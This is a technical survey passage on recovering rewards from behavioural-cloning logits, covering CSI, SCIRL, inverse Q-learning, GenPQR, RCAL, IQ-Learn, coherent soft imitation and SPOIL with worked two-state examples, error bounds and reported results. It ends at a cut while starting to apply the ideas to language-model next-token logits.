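The inverse Bellman equation turns logits into a reward if the analyst knows the transition law. Usually the analyst instead has a set of recorded transitions, which may not cover all states and actions. Four procedures work from such data: SCIRL (2012), CSI (2013), inverse action-value iteration (2020) and GenPQR (2025). Unlike many earlier algorithms, they do not solve the decision process again for each candidate reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) describe that step as difficult when the task has many states and unknown dynamics.

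### Classification followed by regression

CSI, or cascaded supervised inverse reinforcement learning, comes closest to applying the inverse Bellman equation directly. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, split the problem into two standard supervised tasks. The analyst trains any classifier that scores actions, and then computes for each recorded transition from s to s′

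r̂ = q(s,a) − γ max_a′ q(s′,a′)

The last step is to fit a function of s and a to these numbers by regression.

When transitions are random, r̂ depends on the state each step leads to. Least-squares regression estimates the average of r̂ for each state and action, which is the implied reward R_q(s,a). Suppose the "move" button in A fails 20% of the time, leaving the agent in A. With the logits 0, 2, 1 and 0, r̂ is 1.1 when the button works and 0.2 when it fails. The average is 0.92, the same value the inverse Bellman equation gives. The regression doesn't require a separate estimate of how often the button fails.

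The paper guarantees that the expert's policy is near-optimal for the computed reward. A simple bound of this kind follows because q is the table of optimal action values for R_q. Under R_q, the expert loses value only when it takes an action that the classifier does not rank first, and the loss is the gap between that action's logit and the highest logit. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the expert in a share ε_c of the states the expert visits in the long run, and let Δ be the largest gap between two logits in any state. The expert's average loss is then at most ε_cΔ/(1−γ). A regression error of up to δ in every state and action adds at most 2δ/(1−γ). With 1% disagreement, Δ = 2, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.2, of which 0.2 comes from classification and 1 from regression.

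The bound limits how far the expert falls short of optimal under the computed reward, but it does not compare that reward with the expert's own reward. It also requires the regression to be accurate for actions the expert never takes.

### Actions missing from the data

Suppose the expert in the two-state world always moves in A and stays in B, and the classifier has the same four logits. The data then contain only these two kinds of transition, and CSI computes a reward of 1.1 for moving from A and 0.1 for staying in B. The other two actions have no data, so their rewards remain zero in a table that starts at zero. An agent with this reward does best by alternating between A and B, which is worth 5.2 starting from B, compared with 1 for staying there. The full implied reward prevents this by giving −1.8 for moving from B.

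The classifier gives moving from B a logit, but the data don't record where that action leads. Klein and colleagues suggest collecting transitions from a policy that mostly follows the expert but sometimes tries another action. This requires access to the task or a simulator, but no further judgement from the expert about which action is best.

Without such data, an analyst can assign a low reward to every unrecorded action. In the example, −0.8 for both missing actions is just low enough to make the expert optimal again. But the analyst has then assumed, rather than learned from the demonstrations, that the expert avoids actions because they are bad. Klein, Piot and their co-authors also needed heuristics when they gave CSI only expert transitions. They report that it compared well with existing methods in a highway driving simulator and on the mountain car problem, where a weak car must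 rock back and forth to climb a hill.

### Putting the dynamics into the classifier's inputs

Structured classification-based inverse reinforcement learning (SCIRL) accounts for the dynamics before training the classifier. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, R(s) = Σ_i θ_i φ_i(s). For every state and action, it estimates the feature expectation μ(s,a), the expected discounted sum of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert's policy. The value of taking that action and then following the expert is Σ_i θ_i μ_i(s,a). A linear classifier that takes μ(s,a) as its input therefore produces scores with the form of action values, and its weights are also the reward weights.

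In the two-state world, let one feature indicate A and the other B. The feature expectations are then the discounted numbers of steps begun in each state:

| State | Action | Steps in A | Steps in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| A | move | 1 | 9 |
| B | stay | 0 | 10 |
| B | move | 0.9 | 9.1 |

In both states, the expert's action gives up 0.9 steps in A to gain 0.9 steps in B. The classifier can rank the expert's actions first only if B has the larger weight, which is Ng and Russell's condition with a strict inequality. A plain classifier can change its scores in A without affecting those in B, but here the same two weights determine the scores in both states.

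Estimating μ takes about as much work as evaluating one policy. With a simulator, the analyst can run K rollouts for each action in each recorded state. For 400 states, five actions and K = 10, that makes 20,000 rollouts.

Klein and colleagues proved that the expert's average loss under the SCIRL reward is at most

C_f/(1−γ) · (ε_Q + 2γ ε_c R_max/(1−γ))

Here ε_c is the share of the expert's states in which the classifier picks another action, ε_Q measures the error in the action values from misestimating μ, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. C_f measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the expert does, and is at least 1. With perfect feature expectations, C_f = 1, R_max = 1 and a 1% classification error, the bound is 1.8 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 198, while the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200.

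C_f can also be infinite. An expert who moves to B and stays there spends no time in A in the long run, but other policies can visit A arbitrarily often. The theorem then gives no guarantee, however accurate the classifier is.

The zero reward also satisfies the bound. Klein and colleagues reply that SCIRL is very unlikely to return it, since a classifier whose weights are all zero would choose at random.

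When only expert transitions are available, they assume that a wrong action delays the expert by one step and earns nothing in the meantime, so the feature expectation of every other action is γ times that of the expert's action. Under this heuristic, a wrong reward can still rank the expert's action first. In the two-state world, a reward of 1 in A and 0.5 in B would do so in both states, although an agent with that reward would stay in A. The large-margin classifier they used favours small weights and would give rewards of about 0.12 in A and 1.10 in B, which is the right order, but the theorem doesn't cover the heuristic.

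The heuristic nevertheless worked in their main experiment, a simulated three-lane highway with random traffic. The expert's reward favoured speed, penalised leaving the road, and penalised collisions more heavily. SCIRL received between 9 and 400 expert transitions and described the state with 729 features. Over 50 repetitions, Klein and colleagues scored each method's policy by the expert's reward, starting from random states. After about 100 transitions, SCIRL came close to the expert and matched an older algorithm that had the full model of the simulator. One run of SCIRL was also about 100 times faster than one run of the older algorithm. A plain classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. This comparison somewhat favours SCIRL, because its policy is the optimal one for the computed reward, and finding that policy requires the dynamics.

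### Solving for rewards from log-probabilities

SCIRL and CSI use the classifier's scores to rank actions. Inverse action-value iteration, introduced in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, also uses the expert's action probabilities. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose probabilities are the softmax of the ordinary optimal action values. The difference between two actions' log-probabilities is then the difference between their values. To isolate the immediate reward, the algorithm subtracts the discounted value of the next state:

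η(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The rewards of any two actions in a state differ by the same amount as their η values, which gives a set of linear equations for each state. The algorithm starts from terminal states and works backwards. If the task has loops, it repeats the calculation until the rewards stop changing.

The paper's appendix shows that with n actions, only n − 1 of the equations in a state are independent. Adding the same number to all rewards in that state gives another solution. The paper proposes using a solver such as least squares. The least-squares solution with the smallest norm has rewards that average zero over the actions in each state. This solution can therefore match the true reward up to a constant only if the true reward has the same average over actions in every state.

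The simplest reward in the two-state world, 1 for each step begun in B, does not. Under this reward, staying and moving have action values of 8.1 and 9 in A, and 10 and 9.1 in B, so a Boltzmann-rational expert's log-probabilities for the two actions differ by 0.9 in each state. Given these exact probabilities, the algorithm with this solver returns −0.45 for staying and 0.45 for moving in A, and the reverse in B. If the buttons swap effects, an agent with the true reward will go to B and remain there. An agent with the computed reward will press "move" in A forever, collecting 0.45 per step and staying stuck there like the clone. The paper's claim to recover the true reward in closed form therefore holds only with an extra assumption about the reward, even when the model of the expert is correct.

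Inverse Q-learning does the same calculation without a transition law. It estimates action probabilities from counts and learns a table of discounted next-state values from recorded transitions. Deep inverse Q-learning replaces the table with neural networks and the counts with a classifier trained by cross-entropy. To compute the reward of a recorded action, both methods need the next-state values of all the other actions in that state. If an action is missing from the data, the tabular method uses the table's initial value for it, and the deep method uses the network's extrapolation.

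The main test used Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with 50 coloured objects, five actions and a 30% chance of moving in a random direction. The data were 1.7 million transitions whose action frequencies matched a Boltzmann-rational expert exactly. The measure was the difference in value, under the true reward, between the true policy and the one derived from the learned reward:

| Method | Loss in value | Time |
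|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration | 0.09 | 1.8 minutes |
| Inverse Q-learning | 1.47 | 21 minutes |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 11.58 | 8.1 hours |

A small loss shows that the learned reward leads to good behaviour in the same grid, but that reward may still be far from the true one. For example, the zero-average reward in the two-state world would also score perfectly.

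The data were also unusually plentiful, with 256 demonstrations of eight steps each providing 2,048 transitions for 5,120 state-action pairs. Up to about that many demonstrations, a neural version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning did better than the tabular methods because, unlike them, it can generalise between states. Deep inverse Q-learning received the true action probabilities in this test, so the results do not measure the effect of classifier errors.

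A second experiment trained the deep method on 50,000 samples from a simulated driver who was free to use any lane. To obey an added keep-right rule, the algorithm considered only permitted actions when computing values. It drove almost as fast as the original driver and never broke the rule. An agent trained on the true reward for the same number of iterations did much worse. The paper suggests that the learned reward already includes long-term information, which would make it easier to learn from but also different from the reward the driver was trained on.

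### Classification followed by policy evaluation

GenPQR assumes a Boltzmann expert and requires the analyst to supply the information that the probabilities lack. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the analyst does this by choosing a reference policy μ and specifying its average reward g(s) in every state. Choosing a uniform μ and setting g to zero gives the same zero-average assumption as above, but makes it explicit.

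The procedure first fits log π(a|s) with any probabilistic classifier. It then estimates the action values of μ by fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for evaluating one policy with data from another. Starting from Q = 0, the analyst computes a target for each recorded transition,

y = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_a′ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

fits a new Q to these targets by regression, and repeats. The reward is then the advantage of each action over following μ, plus g(s).

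With the original logits of the two-state world, γ = 0.9 and a reward of zero for staying, the exact reward for moving from A is 18.32. Fitted Q-evaluation gives 12.0 after 10 rounds and 18.2 after 50.

The method that GenPQR extends, DeepPQR (Geng and colleagues, 2020), also relies on an anchor action with a known reward. DeepPQR learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the expert took it, whereas GenPQR can use transitions for all actions. The paper compared them in a simulated task with continuous states and deterministic transitions, using the same estimate of the expert's policy and 100 random seeds:

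| Demonstrations | Share of anchor actions | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR | Correlation with true reward, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The gap between the methods is largest when anchor actions are scarce. With 2,500 demonstrations and 40 actions, only about 800 transitions used the anchor, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. But even in the table's easiest setting, with a correct normalisation and a correct model of the expert, GenPQR's reward had a correlation of only 0.73 with the true reward.

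In a task with 20 actions, estimating g from a second data set of noisy measured rewards gave about the same error as using the anchor when there were 100 additional trajectories. With 5,000, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR.

### How errors in the probabilities reach the reward

A classifier can predict actions well and still give a poor reward, because GenPQR adds up log-probabilities over all future steps. Suppose the classifier estimates the probability of staying in A as 0.10 instead of 0.119. The log-probability is wrong by 0.18, but for an agent that always stays, this error is counted at every step, so the estimated value of staying in A is wrong by 1.8. The computed reward for moving from A rises from 18.3 to 20.1, and the reward for moving from B falls from −17.3 to −18.9. At γ = 0.99, the same error would change the value by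 18.

The problem is worse for rare actions. If the expert stays in A once in 1,000 visits, 1,000 recorded visits will contain no such action 37% of the time and exactly two 18% of the time. If there are two, the estimated probability is double the true one, so the log-probability is too high by 0.69, which changes the value by 6.9 at γ = 0.9. If there are none, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The paper suggests keeping the estimated probabilities above some minimum, which again affects the computed reward.

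*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* puts these effects into one bound. The typical error in the reward, meaning the root mean square over the expert's states and actions, is at most

√C_μ · [error in Q + (1 + γ√C/(1−γ)) · error in log π]

C_μ is the largest ratio of μ's probability of taking an action to the expert's. C is C_μ multiplied by two similar ratios that compare the states in the data with those μ visits. If μ and the data match perfectly, both constants are 1, and at γ = 0.9 an error in the log-probabilities can grow by a factor of 10. If μ always takes an action that the expert takes only 1% of the time, C_μ is 100, and the error can grow by a factor of 910 even when the states match perfectly. Choosing a reference policy close to the expert's behaviour avoids much of this growth, but the analyst must then know that policy's average reward.

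GenPQR's bound grows with 1/(1−γ) and SCIRL's with the square of that, but they apply to different errors. GenPQR's bound limits the distance between the computed reward and the true reward when g is correct. SCIRL's bound limits only how far the expert falls short of optimal under the computed reward, and that shortfall is also zero for many wrong rewards.

### How many demonstrations are enough

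Under standard assumptions about the classifier and the regression, GenPQR's error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded transitions, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The classifier's contribution to the error bound is also proportional to 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the true and estimated action probabilities. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes this contribution ten times larger. If the regression model cannot represent the necessary action values, some error remains however much data the analyst collects.

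*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* controls error better by estimating a different reward. Among all rewards that fit a Boltzmann expert, it selects the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. The procedure fits the policy by maximum likelihood and then subtracts the part of α log π that shaping can remove. This subtraction is an orthogonal projection, which cannot enlarge an error, so the factor 1/(1−γ) disappears. The factor returns when the analyst has to approximate an unknown transition law.

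The selected reward may differ from the expert's true reward. For example, suppose a Boltzmann expert with temperature 1 and γ = 0.9 receives a reward 2.22 higher in state B than in state A, whatever the action. The selected reward is −1.85 for staying in A, −0.74 for moving from A, 0.25 for staying in B, and −0.85 for moving from B. It depends on the action, although the true reward does not. More data would make the estimates of these four numbers more precise but would not remove this difference.

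The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how complicated the expert's policy is. If the soft action values are smooth functions of d continuous variables, with smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)) in the number of recorded steps N, up to logarithmic factors. With β = 2, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data for two variables and 128 times as much for ten. The paper proves a lower bound with the same exponent, even for an analyst who already knows the shaping term. Successive steps of one trajectory resemble each other, so they provide less information than independent samples. The upper bound accounts for this by dividing N by the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the state is nearly independent of where the trajectory started.

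A reward with few unknown weights takes less data to recover. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. It fits the weights by min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that minimises how far the expert falls short of the best entropy-regularised policy. The squared error in the weights falls as 1/n in the number of demonstrations. The excess divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's also falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier results of this kind. With deterministic transitions and a correctly specified reward, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

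Errors in the weights count for more in directions that strongly affect behaviour in the original task, so a weight that barely affects that behaviour can still be far from its true value. That weight may matter a lot in a new environment. The theorem also assumes that every change in the weights changes the expert's behaviour. A reward with a separate weight for every state, action and time step violates this assumption, because shaping changes those weights without changing the behaviour.

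## Does the implied reward improve the copied policy?

An agent that optimises the soft implied reward exactly, in the same environment and at the same temperature, recovers the cloned policy. The logits are the soft action values for that reward, and the optimal policy is their softmax, which is the cloned policy. Garg and colleagues prove this as a lemma. Optimising the hard implied reward likewise gives the clone's greedy policy. The agent also repeats the clone's mistakes, because the reward makes them optimal.

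Any improvement must therefore come from something other than the implied reward. The designer can add data on transitions the expert never made, restrict the form of the reward, let the agent interact with the environment, or change the objective, for example by lowering the temperature.

The fork described earlier shows how a lower temperature can help. Going right earns 0.1, while going left earns nothing but leads to a state with two equally good actions. A Boltzmann expert at temperature 1 goes left 63% of the time, so the clone's greedy policy always goes left. The log-probabilities are −0.465 for left, −0.989 for right, and −0.693 for each of the two later actions. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of these log-probabilities, with no entropy bonus, gets −0.465 − 0.9 × 0.693 = −1.089 by going left and −0.989 by going right, so it goes right, which is the best choice under the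 true reward. This works because the soft implied reward of a Boltzmann expert equals the true reward up to shaping. If the expert went left because it preferred to, removing the entropy bonus would make the policy worse.

### How a clone's errors compound

A cloned policy's actions determine which states it sees next. One wrong action can take it to a state that the data do not cover, where it is more likely to go wrong again. In 2013, Piot and colleagues bounded the resulting loss. If the clone disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits in the long run, its average loss is at most

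2εR_max/(1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. For ε = 1% and R_max = 1, the bound is 2 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 200, which is too large to guarantee anything.

A clone can also fail after copying every demonstrated action. Garg and colleagues built a task with three states and 100 steps, in which the right first action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Their single demonstration visited only one of them, but a simple action leads back to it from the other. Behavioural cloning earned 54 points on average, while their method, IQ-Learn, earned 100 because it could interact with the task. A reward implied by the clone's logits would not have helped, because it would have made the clone's arbitrary behaviour in the unvisited state optimal.

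### When estimating a reward beats classification

Piot and colleagues compared the classification bound with the one for SCIRL, which builds the dynamics into the classifier's inputs, and concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors. However, the classification bound holds for every reward, including the true one, while SCIRL's holds only for the reward it computes, so the comparison does not show which method does better under the true reward.

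Their experiments led to a different answer. They compared a large-margin classifier with two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, SCIRL and relative entropy, on 100 random decision processes known as Garnet problems. These had 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states for each action. Each method received one expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99.

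The classifier did quite well when every state-action pair had its own normally distributed reward. It did poorly when the reward was sparse or depended only on the state, and the reward-based methods did better in those cases. Piot and colleagues suggest that an informative reward makes the long-term future less important, so copying individual decisions is enough. Estimating a reward had an even clearer advantage when they changed the dynamics after the demonstrations.

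The reward-based methods also had more information than the classifier. Piot and colleagues turned each computed reward into a policy using policy iteration with the full transition law, which the classifier was not given. The classifier had a separate score for each state and action, so it had no basis for choosing actions in states the expert had not visited. With a reward and a transition law, an agent can plan a route from those states to states where it expects reward.

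### A penalty on the implied reward

Reward-regularised classification for apprenticeship learning (RCAL), which Piot and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses transitions during training and never has to solve a decision process. It minimises

(1/N_E) Σ_i [max_a (q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a_i,a)) − q(s_i,a_i)] + (λ/N_P) Σ_j |q(s_j,a_j) − γ max_a q(s′_j,a)|

The first sum is the large-margin loss over N_E expert decisions, with a margin l of 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The second sum, weighted by λ, penalises the absolute implied reward over N_P recorded transitions, which can include other agents' behaviour. Piot and colleagues chose this penalty because they expected the temporal structure of a task to matter most when its true reward is sparse.

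In the two-state world, let the expert start in B and always stay there. A plain classifier with separate scores for each state has no data on A, so if its scores start at zero, the two actions in A remain tied. Now give RCAL one recorded transition for each of the four state-action pairs, of which the expert supplied only staying in B. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, these scores minimise the loss:

| State | Action | Score | Implied reward |
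|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 4.26 | 0 |
| A | move | 4.74 | 0 |
| B | stay | 5.26 | 0.53 |
| B | move | 4.26 | 0 |

The learner now moves from A to B, although the expert never demonstrated anything in A. This requires both the three additional transitions and the sparsity assumption. Without those transitions, the loss would not depend on the scores in A. The sparsity assumption can be wrong. If the expert stayed in B only because moving is penalised, going there from A would be a mistake.

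When transitions are random, the penalty is stricter than a penalty on the implied reward, because it applies to each transition before averaging. Suppose an action has a score of 0.9 and leads with equal probability to a state whose best score is 0 or one whose best score is 2. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward is zero, but the two transitions give 0.9 and −0.9. The penalty uses their absolute values, so it averages 0.9.

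Piot and colleagues fitted the scores by boosting, as a sum of 30 small decision trees. The loss is not convex, so boosting may not find its global minimum. They tested RCAL with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 on the simulated highway used earlier for SCIRL. They measured the share of the expert's value that the learner lost, averaged over 100 data sets of five expert trajectories each. With expert data alone, RCAL did better than the same classifier without the penalty. When they added 100 random ten-step trajectories, the gap was large. SCIRL did about as well as RCAL with the added data, but with expert data alone, the algorithm that turned SCIRL's reward into a policy failed to converge.

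The same pattern appeared on 100 larger Garnet problems, in which actions lead to nearby states and a tenth of the states have a reward of 1. RCAL did slightly better than the unpenalised classifier with one expert trajectory per data set, and much better when the random trajectories were added.

The test with expert data alone is the better measure of the penalty's effect. The unpenalised classifier cannot use random transitions, so the larger gap when they are added also includes the value of the extra data. Because both tasks had fairly sparse rewards, the experiments do not show how RCAL performs when its assumption of sparse rewards is wrong.

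### IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn trains a single function Q that defines both the policy, as its softmax, and the reward, through the soft inverse Bellman equation. At temperature 1, it maximises

E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′))] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)]

where V is the soft value computed from Q and s₀ is the starting state. The expression inside φ is the soft implied reward. The last term is the most that an agent with an entropy bonus could earn under that reward, scaled by 1−γ. The objective therefore looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with the best agent. A common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4k), which penalises large rewards, more strongly when k is small.

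Without the penalty, φ(x) = x and the objective reduces to behavioural cloning. Along the expert's path, the discounted values of later states cancel as they do in shaping, so the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1−γ)E[V(s₀)]. This leaves the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the average of log π(a|s), and maximising it is the same as minimising cross-entropy. Kang points out that adding any bounded function of the state to Q leaves this unpenalised part unchanged, so IQ-Learn still needs a normalisation, such as an anchor action, to identify the expert's reward.

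When only demonstrations are available, IQ-Learn minimises cross-entropy plus 1/(4k) times the average squared implied reward on the expert's transitions. This objective is close to RCAL's, but it uses softmax instead of the margin and squares instead of absolute values.

The penalty has no effect when transitions are deterministic, the expert always takes the same action in each state, and Q has a separate entry for every state and action. Per-state shifts can then make the implied reward of every expert action zero, whatever probabilities the classifier gives those actions. In the two-state world, suppose the expert always moves in A and stays in B, and the classifier gives these actions probabilities of 0.881 and 0.731. Soft values of 2.946 in A and 3.133 in B then make both implied rewards zero. Training can raise both probabilities towards 1, as plain cloning would, without increasing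 the penalty.

Any gain from the same demonstrations must then come from how a network shares weights between states. Garg and colleagues found such gains in simple control tasks. From one demonstration, IQ-Learn reached the expert's level on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and came close on CartPole, where it balances a pole on a cart. On CartPole, setting γ to zero made training unstable and lowered returns. However, Watson, Huang and Heess note in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) that methods of this kind become regularised cloning when they use only demonstrations. They cite a finding that ValueDICE, a related method, does not necessarily beat suitably regularised cloning.

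IQ-Learn can also collect its own transitions during training, which gives it information about states outside the demonstrations. On simulated robots with ten demonstrations, Garg and colleagues report these average returns:

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn with interaction | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,701 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 3,730 | 5,212 | 5,274 |
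| Ant | 2,272 | 4,683 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 2,057 | 5,288 | 5,313 |

These are large gains over cloning, but the clone had no access to the environment. Watson and colleagues also found that the published program for continuous control differs from the stated objective. It replaces the value at the starting states with the value at the expert's states, which makes Q peak near the expert's actions. They needed this change to reproduce the results with few demonstrations, so the program's success is only partly evidence for the objective.

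Garg and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. The correlations were 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. On Hopper, they correlated total rewards per episode. Such totals can agree closely even when the rewards for individual steps do not, because most of a shaping term cancels along an episode. CartPole is especially easy because its standard reward is 1 for every step. The total is therefore the length of the episode, and any constant positive reward would correlate perfectly with it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be transferred to another environment.

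### Refining a clone with its own log-probabilities

Coherent soft imitation learning starts from a trained clone and keeps its policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Watson and colleagues define the reward as

r(s,a) = α [log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

where π is the clone and p is a prior policy, usually one that chooses every action equally often. With n actions and a uniform prior, this is the myopic reward α log π plus the constant α log n. The constant makes the reward positive for actions the clone takes more often than chance and negative for those it takes less often.

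In states outside the demonstrations, the clone should revert to the prior, so that every action has zero reward and the reward does not favour arbitrary actions. This can also make it worthwhile to return to the demonstrated states, where the clone's usual actions have positive rewards.

At the original temperature, though, the agent still gains nothing by returning to B. Suppose the data cover only B. The clone stays there 95% of the time, and in A it presses each button equally often. With α = 1, the reward is 0.642 for staying in B, −2.303 for moving from B, and zero for both actions in A. An agent that follows the clone in B earns 0.495 per step on average, but the average penalty for departing from the uniform prior is also 0.495, so the soft value is zero in both states.

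Watson and colleagues therefore refine the policy at a lower temperature β. With β = 0.5, the penalty counts for half as much, and the agent in A moves to B 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, this rises to 99.7%. The agent can learn this only with a model of the transitions, an additional data set or access to the environment.

Ordinary neural networks do not reliably return to the prior outside their training data, and Watson and colleagues found that these networks often choose extreme actions there. They used a final layer with periodic functions to approximate a policy that becomes random away from the data. Penalising departures from the uniform prior during refinement made policies diverge, so they penalised departures from the clone instead. They could also update the reward with new data to keep the agent from exploiting errors in it.

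They first tested the method on small tasks with known transitions. One had several goals and started the agent anywhere, and the other had a single starting state, one goal and one forbidden state. After training, they added a random wind to test how well the policies coped with disturbances:

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Coherent soft imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.257 | 0.266 |
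| Several goals, wind | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| One goal | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One goal, wind | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.052 |

In the single-goal task, all three policies matched the expert until the wind blew them into unfamiliar states. Coherent soft imitation then kept most of the expert's performance, while cloning and IQ-Learn lost almost all of it. A simpler reward, from a classifier that separates expert behaviour from other behaviour, also scored 0.044, so the robustness does not require the log-probability reward.

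On simulated walking robots, when interaction with the environment was allowed, coherent soft imitation performed close to the best competing method. On tasks with a complex robot hand, it matched or improved on cloning, while several competing methods performed poorly. Starting IQ-Learn from a cloned policy helped little, because its reward was random at first and quickly made the policy lose the copied behaviour.

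Replacing interaction with a fixed set of additional data made the problem much harder. No method solved the walking tasks from a few demonstrations. With more demonstrations, coherent soft imitation did reasonably well, partly because the initial clone was already good. The harder robot manipulation tasks needed up to 200 human demonstrations. When a clone trained on plenty of demonstrations failed to insert a part using camera images, refinement failed as well.

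Adding a constant to the reward has no effect on behaviour in a task that never ends, but it can change what the agent does in a task that ends on success. Positive rewards encourage the agent to keep the episode going, even if the expert was trying to finish quickly. Watson and colleagues corrected this by subtracting an upper bound from the reward, which made the reward negative at every step.

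They do not claim to recover the true reward, because demonstrations from a second environment or discount factor are often unavailable in practice.

### Offline inverse Q-learning since 2025

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, returned to the case in which the learner has only the expert's states and actions. Their algorithm, SPOIL, uses the objective

L(π,Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − Σ_a′ π(a′|s) Q(s,a′)]

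This is IQ-Learn's objective without the entropy bonus and the reward penalty. If Q is the true action value of the learner's policy π, then L equals the difference between the expert's average reward and the learner's. This Q is unknown, but if it belongs to a known class of functions, a policy that keeps L small for every function in that class must perform nearly as well as the expert.

IQ-Learn would find the best policy for each Q and then optimise Q alone. Without entropy, this has a trivial solution, because Q = 0 everywhere achieves the maximum. SPOIL instead alternates between updating Q and updating the policy. In each round, it chooses the Q that most favours the expert over the current policy, then makes actions with high Q more likely. At the end, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

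The improvement over cloning comes from restricting the class of value functions. If the class contained every bounded table, L could be small for all of them only if the policy matched the expert's action probabilities in the states the expert visits, so the method would reduce to cloning. Moulin and colleagues assume that the action values of every policy are weighted sums of d known features. Under this assumption, their method needs on the order of d/((1−γ)⁴ε²) expert samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the expert's performance. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times as much for a general class of value functions.

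For comparison, Moulin and colleagues cite a bound for cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. Doubling the length therefore requires four times as much data for cloning, while doubling 1/(1−γ), the corresponding quantity for SPOIL, requires 16 times as much. However, the cloning bound assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known class, which may be unrealistic for human demonstrators. SPOIL's guarantee covers any expert but requires the right features for the value functions. They report that a neural network version did better than cloning on standard benchmarks and was competitive with the best existing methods. The guarantee is about the policy's performance, so it does not ensure that the expert's reward can be recovered from the Q functions SPOIL uses along the way.

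*When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) separately estimates the action values of an existing cloned robot policy and uses them to guide further learning through interaction. These values assume the robot follows the clone after taking the action, and they may rank another action above the clone's usual choice. Logits read as optimal action values always rank the clone's preferred action first.

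## Language models: next-token logits as action values

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far by computing a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Pre-training on large collections of text minimises the same cross-entropy loss as supervised fine-tuning, so both are behavioural cloning, with the writers as the experts. Since 2024, several groups have read these logits as action values, and some have used the implied reward to judge responses or train the model further.

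### Text generation as a decision process

The state is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the transition law is known and deterministic. A response ends when the model chooses an end token or reaches a length limit. Each state has only one possible history, because the text records every earlier choice.

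This makes the reward much easier to compute than in the tasks of the previous sections. Without discounting, the soft implied reward is

r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text s with token a added, and V is zero once the response has ended. One pass of the model over a finished response gives all the logits the formula needs. There are no random next states to average over and no missing transitions to collect.

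The choice between the soft and hard formulas can matter more for language models because their vocabularies are large. With 100,000 tokens and a temperature of 1, the two formulas' rewards for a single token can differ by up to log 100,000, or about 11.5. The work described below uses the soft formula.

### From preference labels to plain text

Rafailov, Hejna, Park and Finn made the token-level argument in *From r to Q\** (2024), for models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It trains a language model π so that the quantity

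β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

is higher for the better response. Here x is the prompt, y is the response, β is a positive constant, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the one that training started from. This quantity serves as a reward, and the labels connect it to somebody's preferences.

In *Generalist Reward Models* (June 2025), Li, Xu and colleagues obtain a reward without labels. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward, which they call the endogenous reward. They prove that logits which minimise cross-entropy also maximise the objective of an inverse reinforcement learning method derived from IQ-Learn, then compute the reward with the soft inverse Bellman equation. In *Beyond Imitation* (October 2025), Li, Vu and colleagues make a similar argument for supervised fine-tuning and use the result to reward individual tokens.

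Without labels, the text people wrote is the only evidence of what is good. The proofs about the training objective hold for any text, including text by careless or dishonest writers.

### The total reward is the log-likelihood

If the model's probabilities are the softmax of q/α, then q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), and the reward for a token becomes

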